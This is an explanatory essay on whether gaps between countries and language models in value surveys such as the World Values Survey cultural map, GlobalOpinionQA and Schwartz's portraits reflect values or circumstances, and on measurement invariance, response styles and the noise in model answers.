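For the post-materialist index, respondents choose the two most important of four aims for their country over the next ten years. Maintaining order and fighting rising prices count as materialist aims, while giving people more say in government decisions and protecting freedom of speech count as post-materialist. As with the choice between a good democracy and a strong economy, the answer depends on what people already have. "Most important" can mean what matters most or what most needs attention, so a strong supporter of free speech could sensibly put prices first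 when inflation is at 60%. This is one of the more contestable cases because Inglehart, who devised the index, treated it as a measure of values.

The autonomy index comes from the list of children's qualities. Choosing independence or perseverance raises the score, and choosing obedience or religious faith lowers it. Because respondents may pick only five qualities, their choices show what they think most needs teaching at home. A father who relies on the school to teach obedience might leave it out, however much he values it.

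| Question | Main axis | What the answer reports | Circumstances it can depend on | Is this contestable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Self-expression | Experience | Health, income, safety, modesty | Hardly |
| Trust in people | Self-expression | Factual belief | Honesty of others, cost of being cheated | Somewhat: trusting can be a duty |
| Greater respect for authority | Secular | Wish for a change | Present level of respect, conduct of officials | Yes: some people want more at any level |
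| Signing a petition | Self-expression | Conduct or intention | Laws, opportunity, whether petitions work | Somewhat: "never" can express disapproval |
| Importance of God | Secular | Personal importance | Metaphysical belief | Yes |
| Homosexuality | Self-expression | Moral judgment | Beliefs about its causes and effects, religious belief | Yes: the beliefs may be excuses |
| Abortion | Secular | Moral judgment | The case imagined, beliefs about the foetus | Yes: personhood may be a belief or a value |
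| National pride | Secular | Feeling | The country's record, conventions about pride | Yes: some are proud whatever the record |
| Post-materialist index | Self-expression | Priority for the country | Prices, crime, existing freedoms | Yes: Inglehart read it as a value |
| Autonomy index | Secular | Priority in upbringing | Jobs, schools, religious belief | Yes: parents may want obedience for its own sake |

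The questions about happiness, trust and petition-signing are the weakest measures of fundamental values, and all three count mainly towards the axis from survival to self-expression. A country can therefore move towards self-expression because its people become more honest with strangers and its government stops punishing petitioners, even if nobody's values change. The models also lean most consistently towards the West on this axis. But these three questions can't fully explain that lean, because models lean the same way on moral judgments. Nguyen and Ahmad found that GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-7B and Phi3-Mini all gave homosexuality the top rating of 10.

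Answers to the ten questions are also only loosely related. Tao and colleagues calculate that the map's two axes account for 39% of the variation in individual answers, so a person's position on the map poorly predicts their answer to any one question.

### Four questions from GlobalOpinionQA

Taken literally, the statement "On the whole, men make better business executives than women do" is a claim about average performance. A woman could agree with it because she thinks banks refuse to lend to women or male customers won't deal with them, and strongly disapprove of that. Someone else could disagree with the statement and still think capable women should stay at home.

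Researchers nevertheless usually interpret agreement as an attitude. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker et al., 2026) counts the question about executives towards an axis from gender hierarchy to gender equality. This interpretation is probably right for most respondents, few of whom have seen any data on executives, but it may be more accurate in some countries than in others. Where companies run by women do struggle, more of the people who agree will be describing what they see. The benchmark's question about whether people are better off in a free market has the same problem.

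The question about putting citizens ahead of immigrants includes the condition "when jobs are scarce", so respondents can't answer that there is enough work for everyone. It leaves open how scarce jobs are, whether the immigrants arrived last week or twenty years ago, and what happens to people who can't find work. Respondents in a country with generous unemployment benefits may picture a few difficult months, while those in a country without them may picture a hungry family. If everyone had the same circumstances in mind, the remaining disagreement would be almost entirely about values, specifically whether fellow citizens have a stronger claim to jobs than other people do.

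Another question asks whether people should be allowed to call for violent protests in public, or whether the government should be able to prevent such statements in some circumstances. In Turkey, 57% of respondents chose prevention. The model that Durmus and colleagues tested gave opposite answers depending on how they asked. When they asked in English how someone from Turkey would answer, it chose prevention and cited a history of violent protest and instability. When they asked in Turkish without naming a country, it chose free speech, partly on the grounds that a government could use such a power against its opponents and that violence is already illegal. Two Turks with the same concern for safety and free speech could disagree in the same way if one feared riots more and the other feared the government more.

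Whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable is more clearly a moral question, but people may judge it partly by its likely consequences. Those depend on contraception, how the law treats any resulting children and whether relatives might take revenge. The model gave the answer "depends on the situation" a probability of 67.3%. The question's wording names only the other three options (acceptable, unacceptable and not a moral issue), so human respondents probably had to volunteer that answer, while the model could pick it from a list.

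| Question | What the wording asks for | Circumstances it can depend on | Is this contestable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men make better executives | Factual belief | How firms, banks and customers treat women | Yes: often an attitude in practice |
| Priority over immigrants when jobs are scarce | Judgment under a stated condition | Degree of scarcity, benefits, who the immigrants are | Somewhat: mostly a value once these are fixed |
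| Statements calling for violent protests | Judgment about a government power | Risk of violence, risk of abuse by the government | Yes: some hold free speech as a principle |
| Sex between unmarried adults | Moral judgment | Contraception, law, reprisals, religious belief | Yes: many would condemn it without any bad consequences |

### How researchers have sorted the questions

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to sorting survey questions in this way. The researchers wanted to turn answers from the Integrated Values Surveys into training data for models, so they needed questions relevant to how an assistant should advise people. They divided the survey into 59 groups of questions and labelled each group as one of three types, following the psychologist Milton Rokeach. Prescriptive questions are about what people ought to do, such as whether to put family before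 leisure. Descriptive questions are about how the world is, such as whether elections are fair. What the paper calls primitive questions are about personal practices, such as attending religious services. The researchers kept the 41 prescriptive groups and dropped the other 18, so nearly a third of the question groups in a standard values survey did not count as asking about values in the sense the researchers needed.

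A prescriptive question can still depend heavily on circumstances. When the survey asks whether bribery is justifiable, a respondent may say it sometimes is because her local clinic treats nobody without a payment, even if she hates corruption as much as people in countries where bribery is rare. Agarwal and colleagues also trained a simple program to guess which of five countries a respondent came from using only the survey answers, and it was right 89% of the time. They take this as a sign that the countries have distinct values, but the program would do equally well if people's answers differed because of prices, laws or the conduct of officials.

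Wedgwood and colleagues dropped questions about happiness, life satisfaction, self-rated health and trust in one's family because a model has no life of its own to report on. They then sorted the remaining 101 questions by topic into axes, but these still mix beliefs with values. Their democratic pluralism axis, for instance, includes questions about how fairly the country's elections are run, and a committed democrat under a dishonest government should give those a low score.

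Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, left out questions about income, health and personal experience, and replaced phrases such as "your life" with "human life" so that models would refuse less often. This rewording can turn a question about how important something is to the respondent into one about how important it is to people in general, but the human answers used for comparison were to the original wording.

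Coarser divisions are more common. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) uses 31 World Values Survey questions meant to probe attitudes that are "not purely factual or mechanical", but one asks about confidence in the World Bank, which depends a good deal on what people believe the bank does. *Llms, Virtual Users, and Bias* (2025) separates 196 opinion questions from respondents' characteristics, which include religion as well as age and marital status. Durmus and colleagues had a model label each question in GlobalOpinionQA, but only by topic.

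The choice of questions can affect how much countries seem to matter. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) scored how closely ten models matched individual respondents to the European Social Survey, once using a wide set of value and opinion questions and once using only 21 short portraits of people, which respondents rate by how much each person is like them. With only the portraits, a respondent's country explained much less of the variation in the match for six of the models. The researchers suggest that the wider set may partly capture a country's political climate and media, but they warn against using only the portraits because people with identical abstract values can hold opposite opinions on practical matters.

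No study appears to have gone through the map's ten questions, or GlobalOpinionQA's, and separated what depends on beliefs and conditions from what does not. Any such classification still rests mostly on judgment.

### Separating the belief from the evaluation

The simplest method is to ask about the belief separately. After the statement that men make better executives than women, an interviewer could ask how well companies run by women perform, and then whether a company should prefer a man to an equally capable woman. Someone who agrees with the statement but sees no reason to prefer the man has a low opinion of women's performance, or of their chances, without a preference for men.

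A researcher can also specify the facts in the question, as "when jobs are scarce" partly does. A fuller version would describe a town with 10% unemployment and two equally qualified applicants, one of them an immigrant who has lived there for five years. Concrete cases can help people who don't recognise an abstract term. In pilot work for *LKValues* (2026), a survey of values in Sri Lanka, many respondents rated "political freedom" as not very important when the question named it, but supported it more strongly when the question described a situation. The researchers concluded that respondents were unfamiliar with the term rather than opposed to the value. But a scenario may also raise support by describing a sympathetic person with something to lose, so the two versions may not measure quite the same thing.

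Interviewers can ask what would change a respondent's answer. A woman who wants more respect for authority might say she would stop wanting it if crime fell, which suggests that she values it as a means to safety. But people are not very good at predicting their own reactions, and some, wanting to sound principled, will say that nothing could change their minds.

Anchoring vignettes help when people use the same words for different levels of something. The political scientist Gary King and colleagues introduced them in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004). Respondents rate themselves and then use the same scale to rate several invented people, whose descriptions are the same in every country. Suppose Ana and Bo both rate their own happiness at 3 out of 5. Both then read about a man with a steady job, two close friends and constant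 back pain. Ana rates him at 2 and Bo rates him at 4, so although they gave themselves the same rating, Ana places herself above him and Bo places himself below.

King and colleagues asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in government. Chinese respondents rated their own say higher than Mexican respondents did, but the order reversed once the researchers compared each person's self-rating with the ratings that person gave to hypothetical people described in short vignettes.

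The method assumes that respondents judge themselves and the invented people by the same standard, and that they all understand the descriptions the same way. It corrects for differences in how people use a scale. It doesn't by itself separate beliefs from values, but researchers could adapt it to do so. For the authority question, they could describe three societies, from one where pupils ignore their teachers to one where nobody dares to contradict an official, and ask whether each needs more respect for authority. People in two countries who gave the same three answers would agree about authority, even if they gave different answers about their own countries.

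### A gap before and after beliefs are equal

If a survey asks about both an attitude and a related belief, a researcher can calculate how much of the gap in attitudes between two countries would remain if beliefs were the same in both. The figures below are invented and concern the attitude that employers should put citizens first when jobs are scarce, and the belief that hiring an immigrant puts a citizen out of work.

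| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Share who hold the belief | 80% | 30% |
| Agreement with the statement among those who hold it | 80% | 70% |
| Agreement among those who don't | 40% | 30% |
| Agreement overall | 72% | 42% |
| Agreement overall if 30% held the belief in both countries | 52% | 42% |

The overall figure for country A is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 40% = 72%. If only 30% of its people held the belief, and the belief affected their answers as much as before, the figure would be 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 40% = 52%. The gap between the countries would shrink from 30 points to 10.

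A regression, which estimates how much each factor contributes when the others stay the same, gives the same result. Here it would be

agreement = 0.30 + 0.40 × belief + 0.10 × country A,

where "belief" is 1 for people who hold the belief and 0 for everyone else, and "country A" is 1 for people who live there. The difference in beliefs accounts for 0.40 × (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.20, or 20 of the 30 points. The other 10 points are not necessarily due to values. Country A may have lower unemployment benefits, or its people may imagine a different sort of immigrant, and a regression can only account for circumstances that somebody measured.

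The result also depends on how well the survey measures the belief. Suppose that one respondent in five, in both countries, misunderstands the belief question and ticks the wrong box. The overall gap would still be 30 points, but a researcher who equalised the recorded beliefs would find that about 24 points remained instead of 10. A poorly worded belief question can therefore make a gap that comes mostly from circumstances look like one that comes mostly from values.

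### Loyal answers and convenient beliefs

People don't always say what they believe when they answer factual questions. Someone who says that his country's elections are fair, or that women make poor executives, may be showing which political side he supports. *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (John Bullock and colleagues, 2015) describes experiments with American voters in which small payments for correct answers sharply reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans on factual questions about politics. So at least some of the gap came from people who could answer more accurately when they had a reason to. Researchers can only pay for correct answers if they know what those are, so payment would help with a question about the unemployment rate but not with one about who makes the better executive.

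Values can also affect sincere beliefs. In the invented example, some people in country A may have wanted to favour citizens from the start, then accepted the idea that immigrants take jobs because it justified that preference. The regression would attribute their agreement to the belief, although the belief came from the value. This makes a gap in values look like a gap in circumstances, which is the opposite of the error caused by the careless survey question. The 10 points left over in the example could therefore overestimate or underestimate the gap in values.

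Researchers could help show whether the belief drives people's answers by asking people in both countries to suppose that hiring an immigrant does not put a citizen out of work. If it does drive them, agreement should fall from 72% to about 40% in country A and from 42% to about 30% in country B. If agreement stays near 72% in country A, the belief is probably an excuse or a show of loyalty. People may also have refused to accept the supposition, so the interviewer would need to ask afterwards whether they found it credible.

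## Could a gap come from the survey or the model instead?

People in two countries can use the answer scale differently or understand a question differently, which can produce different scores on a value benchmark when they agree, or the same score when they disagree. A model's answers can also change when a researcher rewords the instructions or alters a technical setting. Gaps that arise in these ways don't reflect what people care about, so researchers need to rule them out before attributing the remaining gaps to values or circumstances.

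### Rating yourself against your neighbours

People rate themselves by comparison with those around them, so the same rating can mean different things in different countries. Heine, Lehman and colleagues (2002), in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, explain this reference-group effect using height. A man who is 5 ft 9 will probably call himself tall where the average man is 5 ft 8, while a man who is 5 ft 11 may call himself short where the average is 6 ft. If a survey asked both to rate their height from 1 to 5, the shorter man could get the higher score.

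Scholars in many fields describe East Asians as more collectivist than North Americans, but when Heine and colleagues collected 76 questionnaire comparisons, only 42 went in that direction, and chance alone would give 38. The psychologists then gave a standard questionnaire to 27 Canadians who had taught English in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada. Everyone answered it in its usual form, then again comparing themselves with "most Japanese" and with "most North Americans", in varying order. On a 0-to-1 measure of effect size, the expected difference was only .03 with the usual form. It was .31 when people compared themselves with the other country, and it reversed when they compared themselves with their compatriots.

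The participants might have been repeating stereotypes about the other country. To check, Heine and colleagues went back to questionnaires from about 1,700 other people, mostly students, who had not been asked to make a comparison. Canadians of Asian descent were more collectivist than Canadians of European descent, and Japanese who had never spent time in the West were more collectivist than those who had. Canada and Japan as a whole did not differ in the expected way. The differences within each country were small (.04), but stereotypes can't easily explain why they were larger than the difference between the countries.

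The effect probably matters most for rating questions, such as how important God is in one's life. A woman who prays every day might answer 7 in a devout town and 10 in a secular one, so the real gap between the two places could be larger than the measured one. The effect should matter less when respondents choose between two aims or say whether they have signed a petition. Anchoring vignettes can help with the rating questions because they give everyone the same people to compare themselves with.

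*What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* questions whether the effect is widespread, using three large international data sets in which people rated their own social class. If they had compared themselves only with their neighbours, national wealth should have made no difference, but people in richer countries consistently rated themselves higher. This is good evidence that respondents don't always use a local standard. The finding may not apply to values, though, because most people know much more about how rich other countries are than about how obedient or independent foreigners are.

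### Habits of answering

Some people avoid the ends of a scale whatever the question, and others prefer them. Psychologists call these habits response styles. Suppose that in two countries 70% of people think divorce is acceptable and 30% don't. In country A they answer 10 or 1, and in country B they answer 7 or 4. The averages are 7.3 and 6.1, although the same share of people approve. The Jensen-Shannon distance between the countries would be 1, its maximum, because the countries share no answers.

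Another habit is describing oneself favourably on every question, which psychologists call halo bias. Replication Index's *Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Personality* (2020) reports that this bias strongly affected Americans' ratings of their own personalities. After correction for it, Japanese respondents were more conscientious, extraverted and open to experience than Americans, and less neurotic and less agreeable. Halo bias can therefore distort comparisons between countries, but personality ratings don't show how much it distorts the World Values Survey.

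Researchers can correct for some response styles by measuring each answer against the respondent's other answers. Someone in country A who answers 10, 1, 10 and 1 to four questions has an average of 5.5 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 4.5. Someone in country B who answers 7, 4, 7 and 4 has the same average and a standard deviation of 1.5. If we subtract the average from each answer and divide by that person's standard deviation, both people score +1, −1, +1 and −1. But the correction would also erase a real difference if people in country A felt more strongly.

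### When the same score means different things

Political scientists often combine several questions into an index, on the assumption that one underlying value affects the answers to all of them. In its simplest form, the assumption is

answer = a + b × value + error,

where a and b are fixed numbers for each question. An index has measurement invariance if the same formula works in every country. The weakest version requires only that the same questions go together everywhere. A stronger version requires the same b, so that a change in the value has the same effect on the answer, and comparing countries' averages requires the same a as well. If b is 1 in both countries but a is 1 in one and 3 in the other, people whose value is 5 will answer 6 in the first country and 8 in the second.

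The political scientists José Alemán and Dwayne Woods used World Values Survey data from 1981 to 2014 to test whether scores on both axes of the cultural map, and on two newer indices, were comparable across countries. They concluded in 2016 that the scores mostly were not, except among a few rich Western countries. But according to Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, their test covered only four of the ten cultural zones into which the political scientist Christian Welzel divides the world, and three of those four zones had only one country each.

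Sokolov ran a larger test, with data from 99 countries, on the index of emancipative values, a successor to the self-expression axis. Its twelve questions cover independence in children, gender equality, free speech and a say in decisions, and the acceptability of divorce, abortion and homosexuality. The index failed even the weakest requirement. In every zone, at least one question was only weakly related to the value it was meant to measure, or was related to it in the opposite direction. But answers to the questions on divorce, abortion and homosexuality were related to one another everywhere. Using a method that allows small differences in a and b, Sokolov found them comparable across all the countries in the survey.

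Welzel and Inglehart think such tests apply the wrong standard, because the index is a total that researchers define and its parts don't have to correlate. A cost-of-living index, for example, includes both rent and food even if one gets more expensive while the other gets cheaper. They add that the index is meant to describe countries, whose averages correlate much more closely than individuals' answers do, and that it is strongly related to the other things one would expect. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, objects that a middling score could then mean tolerance of homosexuality with little interest in children's independence, or the reverse. The index's relationship to other measures is also weak evidence that it reflects values rather than circumstances. Prosperity and good government might raise the index by changing people's values, but an index that only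 recorded people's circumstances would rise with them too.

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, add a more technical argument: many failures of invariance are a matter of arithmetic, because scales have fixed ends and countries have different averages. A yes-or-no version shows how this can happen. Suppose that half the people in each of two countries accept divorce, and that everyone who accepts homosexuality also accepts divorce. If half the people in the first country accept homosexuality, the two answers match perfectly and their correlation is 1. If only 2% do in the second country, the correlation can't be higher than

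(0.02 − 0.02 × 0.5) / √(0.02 × 0.98 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.14.

The questions seem to be almost unrelated in the second country, although nobody there has understood them differently.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues reply in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that several of Welzel's key arguments are conceptually and statistically wrong. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), in *Against the Mainstream*, offer a mathematical proof that differences in averages produce non-invariance. Welzel's side is probably right that a failed test doesn't prove that people misunderstood the questions. But the fixed ends of the answer scale would normally push a correlation towards zero without making it negative, so they don't explain why Sokolov found some questions negatively correlated with the rest of their group. Even if a test fails for a harmless reason, the comparison is still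 unproven.

Most questions in GlobalOpinionQA stand alone, and these tests require more than one question. We therefore don't know whether people in different countries understand such a question the same way, unless someone has asked them.

### Low scores for peace and political freedom in Sri Lanka

In the Sri Lankan pilot survey, respondents rated "political freedom" low by name but supported it in a scenario, which shows how much answers can depend on wording. *LKValues* gives no pilot figures for the two versions. In the main survey, which 205 people answered online, support for political freedom averaged 43% over the questions meant to measure it. It was 11% for democracy, 8% for opposition to corruption and 32% for peace.

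It is hard to believe that two thirds of the respondents didn't care about peace, in a country that had been through a long civil war. The researchers warn against reading the low scores as direct evidence of what matters to Sri Lankans. But they kept only values with more than 50% support in their training data and benchmark, which excluded all four. A developer who used that list could build a model that gave less weight to democracy and peace than Sri Lankans do, because of the wording of the questions.

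### Noise in the models' answers

Nguyen and Ahmad measured how much twelve models' answers to the map's ten questions vary for reasons unrelated to culture. They put every question to each model with 30 different instructions, which combined ten descriptions of the respondent with a neutral, friendly or combative tone. They also repeated one instruction ten times to measure random variation. For each model and question, they then calculated

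noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_models.

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation over the repeats, σ_prompt over the 30 instructions, and σ_models over the different models' average answers. Of 117 model-question pairs with enough usable answers, 49 had a ratio above 1, meaning more noise than signal. The highest ratio was 5.56, for AceGPT-7B on abortion.

| Question | Median ratio | Share of models above 1 |
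|---|---|---|
| Autonomy index | 0.00 | 25% |
| Respect for authority | 0.42 | 33% |
| Homosexuality | 0.57 | 27% |
| Signing a petition | 0.81 | 50% |
| Happiness | 0.87 | 33% |
| Importance of God | 0.95 | 42% |
| Trust in people | 0.96 | 42% |
| National pride | 1.05 | 64% |
| Post-materialist index | 1.18 | 50% |
| Abortion | 1.38 | 55% |

Abortion is among the questions Sokolov found most comparable between countries, but the models are least consistent on it. Llama3.1-8B refused to answer both that question and the one on homosexuality. Larger models were not always more consistent. GPT-4o had a ratio above 1 on six questions, compared with two for the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

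Changing the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, but Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.1. When Tao and colleagues placed GPT-4o on a map with the same scale, its three nearest countries were within half a unit and Jordan was 4.1 units away. A shift as large as Mistral-7B's would make a list of nearest countries meaningless, but it usually wouldn't be enough to make a model resemble Jordan. On average, the friendly and combative tones moved the models further towards self-expression and secular values, so the neutral tone didn't create the Western lean.

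The signal in this ratio is the spread between models, not between countries. Suppose three models rate the acceptability of divorce at 8.0, 8.2 and 8.4 on average, and each varies by 0.5 with the instructions. The standard deviation between the models is 0.2, so the ratio is 2.5, which looks very bad, but all three models are still about six points from a country whose people average 2. A high ratio is a good reason to doubt that one model is more Western than another, but it doesn't show that either is close to that country. It also has no bearing on gaps between human populations, because it isn't calculated from human answers.

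Technical settings can matter as much as wording. A model can either pick the most probable next word every time or draw words at random in proportion to their probability. Libovický had the model Mistral reason before answering and measured the average squared difference between its answers and those of Americans, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was 0.188 when Mistral picked the most probable words and 0.022 when it drew them at random. Germany and Iran, the two countries furthest apart in the comparison, differed by 0.069. Depending on this setting, the same model could look further from Americans than Iranians are from Germans, or about as close to Americans as some Western populations are to each other.

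The setting with the best match was also misleading because Mistral's answers to different questions weren't related to each other in the way Americans' answers were. Libovický measured a distance of 1.62 between the two patterns, while no two of the human populations were more than 0.95 apart. A model can therefore match a country's average answers without reproducing how people's opinions on different questions are related there.

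Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reached a similar conclusion in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), which tested five leading models. According to Nguyen and Ahmad, the tests showed failures of stability (the results depended on how the researchers set up the test), extrapolability (a model's match with a culture on some issues didn't reliably predict its match on others) and steerability (prompts didn't reliably make a model answer from a particular culture's point of view).

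Rankings of models may be more stable than their exact scores. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave twenty models scenarios with two defensible choices each. The ranking stayed much the same across topics and assigned roles, and across English and Russian for the eleven models tested in both, even though scores could shift by more than 20% of the scale. Nguyen and Ahmad's results give less reason for confidence in rankings, but they used survey questions and mostly small models, either of which may explain the difference.

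### Which gaps are left to explain

The difference between Russia and the United States on democracy and the economy is worth explaining further. It is over 40 percentage points, and respondents chose between two options, so a habit of avoiding the ends of a scale can't have produced it. People may still understand "a good democracy" differently, but that is a difference in beliefs or conventions that researchers can ask about. National gaps on abortion, homosexuality and divorce are also worth explaining, since Sokolov's test supports comparing them across countries.

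A half-point difference between two countries' average happiness is much less secure, and so is a country's exact position on the self-expression axis. Equal scores don't prove that two countries agree, because local standards of comparison can hide a real difference. The models' general lean towards self-expression holds up across developers and tones, at least in English. But results from one set of instructions are far from enough to show that a particular model is closest to, say, Finland.

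## Do countries differ less on abstract values than on particular issues?

If people everywhere cared about much the same things and national gaps came mainly from circumstances, people in different countries should agree more about abstract values than about particular issues. Someone deciding whether employers should put citizens ahead of immigrants has to think about unemployment, benefits and who the immigrants are, but can ignore most of that when saying how important it is to help other people.

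The evidence only partly supports the prediction that countries differ less on abstract values than on particular issues. As predicted, countries largely agree on which abstract values matter most, and they differ a great deal on sexual morality. But they differ little on science and the economy, which are also particular issues, and they differ a good deal on how important religion is, which is a fairly abstract question.

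### Ten values and 21 portraits

In 1992 the psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed that people everywhere recognise ten basic values. *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* (2020) explains that he traced them to three requirements of human life: biological needs, coordination with other people, and the survival of groups. He arranged the values in a circle, with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones opposite. A person who puts excitement first will usually rank pleasure and independence high as well, and security, conformity and tradition low.

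The European Social Survey measures these values with 21 short portraits of imaginary people. Respondents rate how much each person is like them on a six-point scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". Each value has two portraits, except universalism, which has three.

| Value | A person in one of its portraits |
|---|---|
| Benevolence | Helps the people around her and cares about their well-being |
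| Universalism | Wants equal treatment and equal opportunities for everyone |
| Self-direction | Wants to be independent and make her own decisions |
| Stimulation | Looks for adventure and an exciting life |
| Hedonism | Wants to have a good time and spoil herself |
| Achievement | Wants to be very successful and have people recognise it |
| Power | Wants to be rich and own expensive things |
| Security | Wants to live in secure surroundings and avoid danger |
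| Conformity | Thinks people should always follow rules and do as they're told |
| Tradition | Follows the customs of her family or religion |

GESIS, a German institute that documents survey scales, recommends subtracting each respondent's average rating from their score for each value, to correct for differences in how people use the rating scale. The corrected scores show a respondent's priorities among the values, but not how strongly the respondent feels overall.

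The portraits depend less on circumstances than most benchmark questions do, but they still depend on them to some extent. A man in a dangerous city may identify with the person who wants secure surroundings because his own aren't secure. Another portrait describes someone who always wants to behave properly, and what counts as proper depends on local convention. Even a large gap between countries on a portrait could therefore come partly from different circumstances.

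### How far countries share the same priorities

Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, schoolteachers from 56 and college students from 54. Benevolence, universalism and self-direction consistently ranked as the most important values, and power, tradition and stimulation as the least important. In 83% of the samples, the average ratings correlated at least .80 with the pattern common to all the samples.

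Countries can still disagree when their ratings are highly correlated. Suppose people in one country rate benevolence at 5.5, security at 4.5 and power at 2.5, while people in another rate them at 5, 4.5 and 3.5. The correlation is exactly 1 because the two sets of ratings rise and fall in proportion, but the second country rates power one point higher.

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, asked how much of the variation in people's values lies between countries and how much lies within them. They used three sets of data, each with a different way of measuring values:

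| Measure | Respondents | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz Value Survey, a list of values to rate | 41,968 students and teachers | 67 |
| Portrait questionnaire | 42,359 people in representative samples | 19, all European |
| World Values Survey | 84,887 people in representative samples | 62 |

Fischer and Schwartz found more consensus than disagreement across countries, and concluded that the results refute strong claims that culture determines values. Values concerning autonomy, close relationships and competence were important nearly everywhere, and people agreed on how important they were. Fischer and Schwartz also checked whether local standards of comparison had hidden real differences or habits of answering had produced the consensus, and ruled out both.

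*Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) reports that, on average, a person's country accounted for only 2% to 12% of the differences between individuals' values. The main exception was conformity, the only type of value on which people agreed within countries and differed between them, as one would expect if a culture were a set of shared meanings. The importance of being devout also varied more between countries than most values did, with about a quarter of the variation lying between countries.

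The figure is a ratio:

share between countries = variance between countries / (variance between countries + variance within countries).

Suppose two countries of equal size have average scores of 4.0 and 4.6 for some value, with a standard deviation of 1 within each country. Each country's average is 0.3 from the overall average of 4.3, so the variance between countries is 0.3² = 0.09. The variance within them is 1, so differences between countries account for 0.09/1.09, or about 8%, of the total variance.

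Another way to understand such a share is to pick one person at random from each of two countries and ask how often the person from the higher-scoring country scores higher. If the countries had the same average, the answer would be 50%. The figures below assume that both countries have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread.

| Share between countries | How often the person from the higher-scoring country scores higher |
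|---|---|
| 2% | 58% |
| 8% | 66% |
| 12% | 70% |
| 25% | 79% |

At 12%, someone guessing which of two people cared more about a value, knowing only their countries, would be wrong three times in ten. Knowing the countries therefore helps, but it is a weak basis for judging an individual.

Whether such shares are large depends on the comparison. *Examining Variability in Values Attributed to Culture* compared values with personality, because few people think that culture determines whether someone is outgoing or anxious. Among 144,857 workers from 31 language groups, language group accounted for 7% to 17% of the variation in values and 3% to 12% of the variation in personality, and the difference was not significant. By this comparison, a person's language group predicts their values about as well as it predicts their personality.

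### The topics that divide countries most

The prediction also requires countries to differ more on particular issues. In *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*, Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025) used answers from 87,882 people in 59 countries to 243 questions in the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. For each question, they calculated how much of the variation in answers was between countries. They also had 20 people sort the questions by topic.

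| Topic | Share between countries |
|---|---|
| Sexuality | 31% |
| Religion | 26% |
| Migration | 17% |
| Corruption | 17% |
| Economy | 13% |
| Science and technology | 9% |

In the survey's grouping of questions, those about the qualities children should learn at home had a between-country share below 10%. Palikot and colleagues count these qualities among the signs of what a society values, and take the low share as evidence that culture plays a limited part in values. No question had a share above 50%, so even on sexuality and religion, answers varied more within countries than between them.

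The top of the table fits the prediction. People who all rate benevolence highly still disagree sharply about homosexuality, as we would expect if they applied similar values with different beliefs. The bottom of the table fits less well, because the benefits and drawbacks of new technology are also particular issues, yet countries differ no more on them than on abstract values.

The economic questions are among the least divisive, even though incomes differ enormously between the 59 countries. If people answered mainly from their conditions, we would expect the opposite. One possible reason is that several of them are about a change from the present, such as whether incomes should be more equal. A Swede and a Brazilian who want different amounts of inequality could both answer yes.

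In two other survey questions with the same wording and answer options, respondents said how important family and religion are in their lives. The answers about family hardly differed between countries, while those about religion differed a great deal. Both questions are equally general, so the topic must matter more here than abstraction. The two topics that divide countries most, sex and religion, are also the ones on which people are most likely to appeal to religious belief.

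The exact order of topics isn't very reliable. When Palikot and colleagues added the European Values Study, which brought in many more Western countries, the shares for the same questions correlated at only .60 with the original ones. The shares also depend on the form of the question. Respondents either pick a child quality or don't, but they rate the acceptability of homosexuality from 1 to 10, and yes-or-no questions usually give lower shares even when the underlying opinions differ just as much.

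### One value, different acts

Most people who think foreigners have different values have probably seen how foreigners behave, not how they answer a values questionnaire. Hanel and colleagues mention a survey in which three quarters of people in Ontario felt that Muslim immigrants had fundamentally different values from their own. Hanel and colleagues suspected that people in different countries hold similar values but connect them with different actions.

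Hanel and colleagues tested this with 630 people, mostly students, in north-east Brazil, south-west India and south Wales. Each participant received four values from a list of 23, such as equality, loyalty and protecting the environment, and described situations in which each was important, including who was there and what they did. The researchers counted the most common words and reread the answers to see what people had meant by them.

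The researchers expected local conditions to shape the examples people gave. Brazil's homicide rate was 25 times Britain's, so Brazilians might connect family security with protection from violence. People in a dry region might protect the environment by saving water, while people with a recycling service might think of sorting their rubbish. The examples did show several meaningful differences between countries, but they also varied widely within each country.

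In a second study, 677 participants could match an act to the value it came from, even when only people in another country had thought of it. Countries therefore seem to differ in which examples come to mind first, not in what people understand by the value. For example, someone who moved from Cardiff to a dry part of Brazil could start saving water without changing their values.

The evidence is only suggestive. The participants were mostly students from well-off families, who may differ less between countries than the general population does, and only about 25 to 45 people in each country wrote about any one value. The Indian participants answered in English on paper, while the others answered online, and Hanel and colleagues found some of the Indian answers hard to interpret. People can also recognise that lying to protect a friend is loyal without approving of it.

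Hanel and colleagues describe earlier research in which people in Turkey valued equality as much as people in other European countries but supported gender equality less. In most of those countries, people who valued equality more also supported gender equality more, but in Turkey the relationship was slightly negative.

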